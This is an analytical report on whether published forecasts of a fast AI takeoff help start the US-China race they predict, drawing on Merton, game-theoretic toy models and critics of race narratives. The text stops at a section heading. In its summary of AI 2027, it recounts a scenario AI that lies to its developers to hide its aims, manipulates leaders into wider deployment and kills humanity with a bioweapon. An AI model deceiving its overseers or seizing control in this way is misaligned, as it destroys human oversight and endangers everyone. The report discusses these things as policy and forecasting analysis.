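# Do Forecasts of a Fast AI Takeoff Speed Up the Race They Predict?

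## What the forecasts say, and how a forecast can change what it predicts

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff, one of months or a few years, mostly reason that AI could do AI research, so systems good enough at it could build better systems, which could build better ones again. Two long forecasts have brought this idea to a wide public since 2024. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted automated AI researchers by about 2027 and a race with China in which the US government would end up running the American effort. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave a dated account of a similar race that ends either in human extinction or in a narrow escape. Some critics suspect that such predictions help to start the race they describe.

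### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. By the time his 165-page essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AGI has no agreed definition, but Aschenbrenner uses the term to mean roughly AI that can do the work of an expert colleague.

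His case begins with trends in effective compute, which he measures in "orders of magnitude", or tenfold increases. Effective compute combines the processing power used to train and run AI with gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. He estimated that raw compute and algorithmic efficiency were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year. Such growth, along with improvements such as turning chatbots into agents, led from GPT-2 in 2019, which he likened to a preschooler, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he likened to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, so he considered AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

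The chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI progress will continue past human level. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Aschenbrenner needs only a narrower premise, that AI can do AI research. He thought it could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The computers available then could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He argued that a million times the labour would make research only ten times faster, but that this would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The outcome would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans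 at nearly all intellectual work.

The obstacle he took most seriously was that experiments need compute, and millions of automated researchers would have no more of it than the humans before them. He answered that they would waste less, because they would catch bugs before running anything, test ideas at small scale, and guess better which experiments deserve a large run. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also resist automation, which he thought could add a couple of years. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but he replied that a million-fold rise in research effort is far larger than any rise that past progress required. The factor of ten is still a judgement. He based it on conversations with colleagues and on his observation that some human researchers get ten times as much as others out of the same computers, and in 2024 there was little automated research to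 check it against.

A faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, probably enough to disarm a nuclear power, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He thought China could compete by building power plants faster and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also wanted a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months during the explosion to check its systems, which a country only two months ahead could not do. He called an early safety treaty with China fanciful, because either side could gain so much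 by secretly racing ahead, and he would offer Beijing a deal only once an American victory was clear.

*IV. The Project* predicts that the mood in Washington will turn sombre around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028 the government will have some form of AGI project, perhaps through contracts like those it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence will exist by 2030. Aschenbrenner described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". But he also wrote that if a government project is inevitable, an earlier start seems better, and he insisted that the United States must win, so a reader in government could fairly take the essay as advice.

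His account of why the government acts matters more here than his dates. He expects officials to act once they, along with scientists and executives, come to believe that superintelligence is close, much as the Manhattan Project got going only after most scientists believed in the bomb. Because that belief is one of the causes in his forecast, an essay that spreads the belief could help bring about the events it predicts.

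### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI later hired him, and he broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by his co-author Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted the sequel, *AI 2027*, one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

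Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain, the leading American company in their scenario, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart, to avoid singling out real firms. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat both China and its American competitors. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. In mid-2026, hawks in the Chinese Communist Party warn that China can no longer ignore the growing race. The General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, begins to nationalise AI research, and nearly half of the country's AI compute goes to a single collective around DeepCent.

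In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the US government responds by working more closely with the company. AI takes over coding and then research. The scenario's multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up progress in AI research, is 4 with the first superhuman coder, 25 with the first superhuman researcher and 2,000 with full superintelligence.

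Then OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about work that could expose its real aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry. China is only a few months behind, and the company's leaders and senior defence officials have to decide whether to carry on. In the race ending they carry on, and the AI cites the competition with China to get people to deploy it ever more widely. It helps the country industrialise with robots and kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending they fall back on a less capable model, outside researchers join the work, and the company switches to designs whose reasoning people can monitor. The United States also merges its leading projects to give OpenBrain more resources. The result is a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The American side then strikes a bargain with China's AI, which is weaker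 but misaligned (it has goals its makers did not intend). The authors presented all this as prediction, not advice.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team started from much the same premises but drew different lessons. Both expected automated research, a short takeoff, a Chinese rival close behind, and laboratories that leak secrets. For Aschenbrenner, the great danger is a lead too small to be safe. In *AI 2027*, the catastrophe happens because decision-makers with a small lead refuse to give any of it up. An official persuaded by either text might want to go faster or to stop, and reading the texts more closely will not settle which.

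Several forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly. The large change came on November 10, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The November update also puts the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. The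 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees about the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR measured the automation of AI research, which leaves open whether an automated researcher can reach superintelligence without, for example, slow data collection in other fields.

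### Dates, speeds and races

Tadepalli's objection depends on the distinction between timelines and takeoff speed, which popular discussion often blurs. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. One person can expect human-level AI next year and a takeoff lasting two decades, while another expects it in 2045 and a takeoff lasting six months.

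A takeoff can start later than forecast and, separately, can last longer than forecast. *AI 2027* puts the whole takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (a preliminary look in July put it nearer 75%). They calculated that at 65% the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting longer than in the scenario.

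How fast a takeoff could go depends on what AI has to improve. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops. In the first, AI improves only software, and the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Aschenbrenner's one-year explosion is of this kind. If software alone cannot sustain the acceleration, AI must also design better chips, which is the second loop. If that is still not enough, AI must also improve chip manufacturing, which is the third, and the pace then depends on how long it takes to build factories.

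A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014). If takeoff lasts twenty years, a country six months behind has somewhat weaker systems and plenty of time to copy the leader, whereas in a one-year takeoff, six months could separate human-level AI from something vastly stronger. A forecast of a fast takeoff therefore gives a government more reason to fear coming second than a forecast of an early takeoff does.

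In this report, a "race" is a competition in which each side goes faster than it otherwise would because it fears the other will arrive first. A company that builds data centres at top speed because customers are queueing is competing for profit, but it isn't racing in this sense, since it would build just as fast if its rivals had no chance of reaching superintelligence. Large spending alone is therefore weak evidence of a race.

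### Merton's bank and the path from page to laboratory

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term for a prediction that causes its own fulfilment in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His example is the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932. It can quickly turn a large part of its resources into cash but, like any ordinary bank, could not repay all its depositors at once. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour hurry to withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails, making the rumour true.

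Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy has two parts, and both matter for AI. The prediction must be false at first, meaning it would have failed if people had ignored it, and it must come true because people believe it and act on that belief. A correct weather forecast meets neither condition. Merton also noticed that whoever made the prediction can then cite the outcome, such as a bank's collapse, as proof of having been right all along.

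He also mentioned the opposite case, a prophecy that fails because people act on it. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", a term he took from the logician John Venn, though "self-defeating forecast" is plainer. In a 1936 paper, he had given the example of Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate while the masses grew poorer. He suggested that socialist agitation based on this forecast helped workers organise, which slowed the trend. A warning that prompts people to prevent a disaster is also self-defeating, and its author may look foolish even though the warning helped.

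In Merton's example, depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. An important difference with AI is that belief can't make an algorithm work. A forecast can speed up AI only by bringing in more money, talent, chips and electricity, and a shortage of these may or may not be what limits progress.

A forecast of a fast takeoff could speed up the race in roughly the following way. Someone publishes the forecast, and people with money or power come to believe it or use it to argue for something they already wanted. In response, investors pay for data centres, and a government funds laboratories, restricts exports or waives rules. A rival interprets this as a bid for dominance and speeds up too. The extra effort on both sides then makes AI progress faster than it would have been.

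International relations scholars have names for two parts of this process. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures become acceptable, and a forecast of decisive strategic advantage can easily be used this way. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, so the two can start a race even if neither wants one.

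Any step on this path can fail. Officials may never read the forecast, or may have held the same view for years. Investors may have been seeking ordinary returns. A rival government may be responding to export controls that came before the forecast, and would have done so anyway. Extra billions may not speed up development if there is a shortage that money cannot fix quickly. Belief in the forecast can also lead to restraint, meaning that companies or governments slow, limit or pause frontier AI development, alone or by agreement. Settling any of these points would require a comparison with a world in which nobody published the forecast, and nobody can observe that world.

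### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on how the reaction varies with the forecast. Suppose a published forecast says AI will arrive in *f* years, and *R(f)* is the number of years it actually takes, given everyone's reaction to the forecast. The forecast is correct when *R(f) = f*.

In the first example, the reaction to a forecast is mild. Without any forecast, AI would arrive in 10 years. For each year that the forecast is below 10, somewhat more money comes in, and AI arrives 0.3 years sooner. A forecast of 3 years is 7 years below 10, so AI arrives 2.1 years sooner, in 7.9 years.

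Now suppose that AI would again arrive in 10 years if governments did nothing, but that they react to some forecasts. They ignore any forecast of 5 years or more, while a shorter one sets off a crash programme that brings AI forward by 6 years. A forecast of 10 years then comes true because governments ignore it, and a forecast of 4 years also comes true because it triggers the programme.

In the restraint case, AI would arrive in 4 years without intervention, but a forecast of less than 5 years frightens governments into a pause that adds 4 years. If a forecaster publishes the honest figure of 4 years, AI therefore arrives in 8. If the forecaster anticipates the pause and publishes 8 years instead, governments see no reason to pause and AI arrives in 4.

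| Published forecast (years) | Arrival, mild reaction | Arrival, threshold reaction | Arrival, restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

With the mild reaction, the 3-year forecast only partly fulfils itself. AI arrives 4.9 years later than predicted, but 2.1 years sooner than it would have without the forecast. Anyone grading the forecast afterwards would mark it a failure, even though it sped up what it predicted, so we can't infer much about a forecast's influence from a missed date.

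The threshold case has the opposite problem, because a perfect record doesn't show whether the forecaster predicted the future or helped cause it. The forecaster who published 4 years was right, but so would be a forecaster in a world where AI was always going to take 4 years. The forecast of 10 years is also correct, but it isn't self-fulfilling, because AI would have taken 10 years even if nobody had published a forecast. Since either forecast would prove accurate, a forecaster who understood the threshold would be choosing between two futures when deciding which number to publish.

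With restraint, no published forecast can be correct, because any forecast under 5 leads to an outcome of 8 and any forecast of 5 or more leads to an outcome of 4. A forecaster can therefore know exactly what will happen and how everyone will react, and still be unable to publish a correct forecast.

### When a public forecast can be right

In 1954, Herbert Simon and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in two papers that a published prediction can be correct even when people react to it, as long as the reaction is continuous and the predicted quantity stays within fixed bounds. Many people had assumed this was impossible. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Simon considered a pollster whose published figure draws some voters towards the expected winner or the expected loser. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg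 and Modigliani considered cases such as the price of a good whose producers adjust their output to the forecast price.

Continuity means that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome. The proof is simple for one quantity. Suppose forecasts and arrival times both lie between 0 and 20 years. At a forecast of 0, the actual arrival cannot be earlier than the forecast, and at a forecast of 20, it cannot be later. As the forecast rises from 0 to 20, the arrival time minus the forecast therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below. Because this difference changes continuously, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct even after everyone has reacted to it. A fixed-point theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proves the same result for several quantities at once.

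The restraint case violates the continuity condition. At a forecast of 5 years, its arrival time drops from 8 years to 4, skipping the value at which the forecast would have matched the outcome. The threshold case also jumps but still has two correct forecasts, so continuity is sufficient for a correct forecast to exist but not necessary. The theorem guarantees only that at least one correct forecast exists. There may be several, the forecaster may not know the reaction well enough to find one, and the future that a correct forecast brings about may not be good.

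An accurate forecast becomes possible again if the pause shortens gradually as the forecast gets longer. For example, the pause could last 4 years for any forecast up to 4 years, then shrink steadily to zero as the forecast rises from 4 to 6 years. A published forecast of 5 years and 4 months would then produce a pause of 1 year and 4 months, and AI would arrive in 5 years and 4 months, as predicted.

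Real governments do not usually react so smoothly. They either sign a treaty or don't, and crash programmes tend to begin with a single decision. But forecasters often publish probabilities, and these can still be accurate when the response is all or nothing. Suppose that publishing a chance *p* of AI within 5 years produces a pause with probability *p*, and that AI arrives within 5 years unless there is a pause. The true chance of early AI is then 1 − *p*, so a forecast of 90% would make the true chance 10%, while a forecast of 50% would be correct.

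The AI Futures Project now revises its forecasts several times a year, which raises the question of whether repeated correction settles on a stable forecast when the forecast itself affects the outcome. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied this question for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For instance, a bank whose model predicts default can respond by charging a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best available for the conditions it brings about. They proved that retraining on fresh data converges on such a prediction when the world's reaction is weak enough compared with the curvature of the model's loss function. For a forecaster who publishes a single number and is scored by squared error, this means that repeated revision converges if a change in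 the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the forecast changed.

In the toy model, the mild reaction passes that test because a one-year change in the forecast moves arrival by only 0.3 years. If a forecaster publishes 3, the model gives an arrival of 7.9. Publishing 7.9 gives 9.37, publishing 9.37 gives 9.81, and further updates approach 10. The smoothed pause fails the test because, near the correct answer, a one-year change in the forecast moves arrival by two years in the opposite direction. A forecaster who starts at 5.2, only slightly off, gets 5.6, then 4.8, then 6.4, and then swings between 4 and 8 forever. If readers react strongly, frequent updates can make a forecaster less accurate, even if each update is honest.

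Forecasters already use a simpler solution, which is to make the forecast conditional. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast on the condition that nobody undertakes a substantial deliberate slowdown, and Mowshowitz likewise noted that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. In the restraint case, publishing a forecast of "4 years unless there is a pause" doesn't make it wrong, because a pause no longer counts against it. But the condition accounts only for slowdowns. In the threshold case, "4 years unless somebody slows down" comes true because the forecast set off a crash programme, and the condition doesn't reveal this. To guard against that, a forecaster would also have to estimate when AI would arrive if nobody sped up because of the forecast.

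## The case that race forecasts help create the race

The worry that talk of an AI race could start one is older than *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. In 2017, China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles began to fear losing a race, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the dangers of a race narrative separately from those of an actual race. The distinction matters because people who wrongly believe they are in a race can do damage before any race exists.

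Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that competitors would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a fuller list of the risks of an actual race between the United States and China. The United States might lose. The race might lead to war, either because each side misjudged the other's strength or because a country that saw itself falling behind attacked while it still could. Both countries would also have less time to make AI safe and more reason for secrecy, so people might lose control of AI.

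Talk of a race can cause some of this harm by itself. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article on military AI, denied that there was an arms race but warned that the perception of one could lead competitors to skimp on testing. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards than the United States kept during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. In that period the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, recommended capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, but AI has no agreed limit of this kind.

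Race talk can also cut policy debates short. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Such talk may also start an actual race if a rival hears and believes it.

### Saving the nation or saving humanity

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of a "referent object", the thing to be saved, such as a state. The declaration succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The number of deaths does not determine which threats are treated this way. Hardly anyone would expect a country to bomb a power station just across its border because the air pollution killed ten of its people a year, but many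 would expect it to bomb the launch site if a missile from the same place killed five.

Critics applied this theory to *Situational Awareness* soon after it came out. They began with the referent object, which they took to be the United States. The essay uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner also wrote of protecting "the free world", but the critics thought this would make little practical difference, since Cold War governments defended the free world with much the same methods they used to defend themselves.

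The choice of referent object determines who the enemy is. If the nation has to be saved, the enemy is another nation, and the familiar remedies are military strength, deterrence and secrecy. A pause then seems to help the enemy. If humanity has to be saved, the enemy is the AI itself, and the obvious remedies are mutual restraint and inspections that limit each country's sovereignty. A government can't easily pursue both, because it can't share research with a rival for safety and also hide that research to stay ahead. The political scientist Nathan Sears found that when great powers failed to deal with threats to all of humanity, the national framing had usually prevailed.

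Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly so that the leader could stop for six months to check its systems without being overtaken. The critics doubted that officials would ever stop. To build the lead, a government would have to convince itself and the public that survival depends on supremacy. People who believe that will want to extend the lead rather than pause, so the government would have to undo the belief before it could stop.

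They also argued that a race can begin with no real competitor. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War it built up its arsenal to close a "missile gap" that did not exist. Once officials believe survival depends on supremacy, they no longer need evidence that a rival is close behind, because they can always imagine one. A country that speeds up for this reason is at first the only one racing, but the country it fears may notice and speed up too.

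The critics' most direct claim about speed is that if AGI cost ten or a hundred times what Aschenbrenner estimated, only a very large government project could build it, and it would take much longer without a national emergency to justify the spending. They added that countries would then lose little by pausing, since they would only be avoiding an enormous expense. So far, private companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres without such a project. Fear of China may have encouraged some of that investment, but the theory of securitisation is about extraordinary measures by states, and it explains little about companies that expect to make a profit.

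### What "AI 2027" leaves out

*AI 2027* is harder to accuse of promoting a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that countries should not race, distinguishes people who advocate a race from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who predicted one without endorsing it. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues deny attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and write, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

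Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, criticized the scenario in a Reboot interview, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She argued that its smooth story and its authors' credentials as forecasters make events look almost inevitable, especially to readers who have not thought much about AI. She would have preferred that it name the main drivers of AI progress and explain how people could change them. The scenario does contain a choice, but a committee of executives and officials makes it, and almost no reader will ever sit on such a committee. Huang also thought the scenario gave too little weight to coordination, which is central to discussions of climate change.

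By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her online that his team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have that much influence. He said that recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where AI was heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence. Huang suspected that he underrated his own influence and asked why the team had not waited and published the scenario and recommendations together. The AI Futures Project published its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, more than a year after the scenario. Rendall and colleagues list it among proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium.

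Essays by the heads of AI companies also often present AGI as inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares essays by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and finds that both treat AGI as bound to arrive and their own companies as indispensable to making it go well. If readers accept that AGI is coming anyway, the only question left is who should build it, which favours the companies already doing so.

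Huang's only evidence about readers is a friend in AI safety who found *AI 2027* depressing. If discouraged readers give up on restraint, the forecast removes opposition to a race without adding anyone to it. Her criticism therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about *Situational Awareness*.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which challenges the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He considers it dangerous because Americans' insistence that China is racing could cause it to start.

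Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument allows that superintelligence may be possible and important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he sets out the assumptions behind a race for lasting dominance, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will at some point make such a lead possible. The fiction he describes is about what China is doing, so someone could accept most of Aschenbrenner's account of the technology and still agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh about China.

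In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that the race to AGI was real but that American companies were running it against each other, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". They thought China's government was more interested in spreading AI through its economy. In this version of the self-fulfilling forecast, an American company that fears an American rival can use the Chinese threat to obtain cheaper power or weaker rules, and progress speeds up whether or not China reacts.

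The sources for this case overlap a good deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, co-wrote the 2018 paper and the 2025 article, and took part in the research behind Transformer's account. Rendall and colleagues also draw on him for their description of China. Agreement among these sources should therefore not count as several independent findings.

### One round of a security dilemma

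In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They argue that this belief creates a security dilemma.

Suppose officials in Washington come to believe that whoever reaches superintelligence a few months ahead of everyone else will dominate the world. They want to keep China from getting there first, though they have no wish to dominate it themselves. So they subsidise data centres, restrict exports of advanced chips and make some research secret, and they regard all of this as defensive.

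Officials in Beijing see a rival that is building up its computing power, trying to limit China's, and hiding its work. They cannot tell what the data centres are for, because the same chips can train a customer-service agent or a system that attacks power grids. Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise. American leaders may also be saying publicly that they intend to dominate. Chinese officials who wanted to use AI mainly in factories and hospitals now find it harder to win arguments against colleagues who want a national AGI programme. Beijing approves the programme, also for defence.

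American intelligence agencies discover the programme. It looks like proof that China was racing all along, and the people who predicted a race can cite it as confirmation. Washington increases its spending and tightens its controls. Both governments start the next round with more computing power and less trust, and each would have preferred the situation before the first round.

At least part of this resembles real events. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American technology controls and China's response as a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Just before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the White House announced in its AI Action Plan that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference said this made things very hard for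 people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The dilemma requires this kind of effect on Beijing's internal arguments, but the evidence here is one remark, reported by an American who was there.

A simple game shows what a forecast could change. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to one country. The same values apply to its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
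|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but holding back alone is a disaster. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third. A country that puts the chance at 20% holds back, since that is worth 3.2 against 2.8 for racing. If a forecast persuades it that the chance is 40%, it races, since that is worth 2.6 against 2.4 for holding back. The rival sees this, raises its own estimate and races too. The forecast has caused a race without any change in the technology, much as a rumour of insolvency causes a bank run in Merton's example.

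A forecast of decisive strategic advantage works differently, because it raises the value of winning. Suppose that racing while the rival holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival's intentions no longer helps. Restoring restraint would require changing these values, for instance with a treaty that punishes cheating.

A third possibility is that nobody can control superintelligence. Every outcome except mutual restraint is then worth 0 to everyone, so a country never gains by racing. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that a superpower will win the "dominance doctrine" and the belief that people will lose control the "extinction doctrine". Adherents of both expect similarly rapid progress. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely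 dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A fast-takeoff forecast can therefore push readers toward racing or toward restraint, depending on whether they believe more strongly in the benefits of winning or in the dangers of the race.

Arbel and Tokson add that racing may fail even on its own terms, because knowledge about AI leaks and a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The release still showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. This is better evidence of one country's progress accelerating another's than anything in the security dilemma, but the cause was a working product, which is much more useful to a rival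 than a forecast that something may be possible.

### Which steps have evidence

Plenty of evidence shows that people use race talk to get what they want, but less shows whether it works. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In securitisation theory's terms, Altman tried to securitise AGI, and part of his audience did not accept it.

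The word counts from *Situational Awareness* have the same limitation. They are decent evidence of what Aschenbrenner wanted readers to protect, although a longer count that compared the essay with other writing on AI policy would be better. But they are not evidence of what readers came to believe. A single vivid passage on the Gulf War could influence readers more than thirty mentions of national security, and officials may have worried about China long before they read the essay. To measure its effect, a researcher could give one group of officials the original and another a version that presents AI itself as the enemy, then compare the policies they favour. Without such an experiment, the best evidence would be a decision that officials made after reading the essay, defended with its arguments, and probably would not have made otherwise.

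Theory gives some conditional support to the claim that racing leads to corner-cutting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two countries that must decide whether to use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. The country that is behind waits until it has caught up if hostility is only moderate or if it is not very capable. It gambles if hostility is high and it is already close to the leader. Race talk would therefore do most harm between near equals, by making them more hostile. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He openly accepted the trade-off, but we can't tell from this whether talk of a race persuaded him or merely gave him a justification.

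The argument is weakest on how China reacts. Arbel and Tokson write that the race metaphor "may" operate as a hyperstition and that policymakers "might" construct the threat they fear, but a few sentences later they drop the hedge and say the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. They do not identify a Chinese decision that American race talk caused. Rendall and colleagues more carefully say that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

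The critics' claim that American race talk can make China race is also in tension with their claim that China was not racing in 2025 or, according to Rendall and colleagues, in October 2026. By the critics' own account, Americans have talked of a race since 2017. If some nine years of this talk have not had the predicted effect, the effect may be weak. The critics could answer that governments react at a threshold, so years of calm do not rule out a sudden crash programme. They could also answer that Washington has sent mixed signals. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because almost any Chinese behaviour would then be compatible with it.

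### When the warning is true

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the original belief to be false, but much of the critics' case does not. A fast-takeoff forecast typically combines three claims: that AI will soon automate its own research, that the first country to get there could dominate the others, and that a rival is already trying. Only the third can come true in the way Merton described, because acting on it can provoke the rival into trying. The first two depend mainly on how the technology works, but governments that act on them can still start a race, even if both claims are correct.

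Arbel and Tokson dispute the second claim. They expect diminishing returns, limits on hardware and electricity, and quick copying to prevent any lasting lead, even if AI learns to improve itself. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed gives some reason to doubt that diminishing returns will slow a leader down, though it does not show that a leader could keep its rivals from catching up. The security dilemma works whether or not Arbel and Tokson are right. If they are right, racing is a mistake, and correcting that mistake should reduce racing. If they are wrong, a country that races may be responding sensibly to a real danger, and its rival will respond sensibly in turn.

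An important objection is that showing a forecast affects the future doesn't show that the forecast is wrong or that its author should have kept quiet. Someone who shouts "fire" in a burning theatre may cause a crush at the doors, and people may get hurt, but the shout is still true and silence could be worse. The critics are also trying to change events through their writing. Arbel and Tokson hope that if policymakers stop believing in a race, they will stop running one, but if China did turn out to be racing, persuading Americans otherwise would do harm too.

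Critics also cannot easily avoid repeating what they criticise. Rendall and colleagues urge the United States not to provoke a race, but to explain the danger they have to describe how superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage. An official could take that description from their paper as easily as from Aschenbrenner's essay. Authors can, however, choose what to present with it. Aschenbrenner added a rival and an instruction to win, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a catastrophe and a narrow escape, and Huang would have added a list of things that people could do.

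## The case that forecasters report a race they did not start

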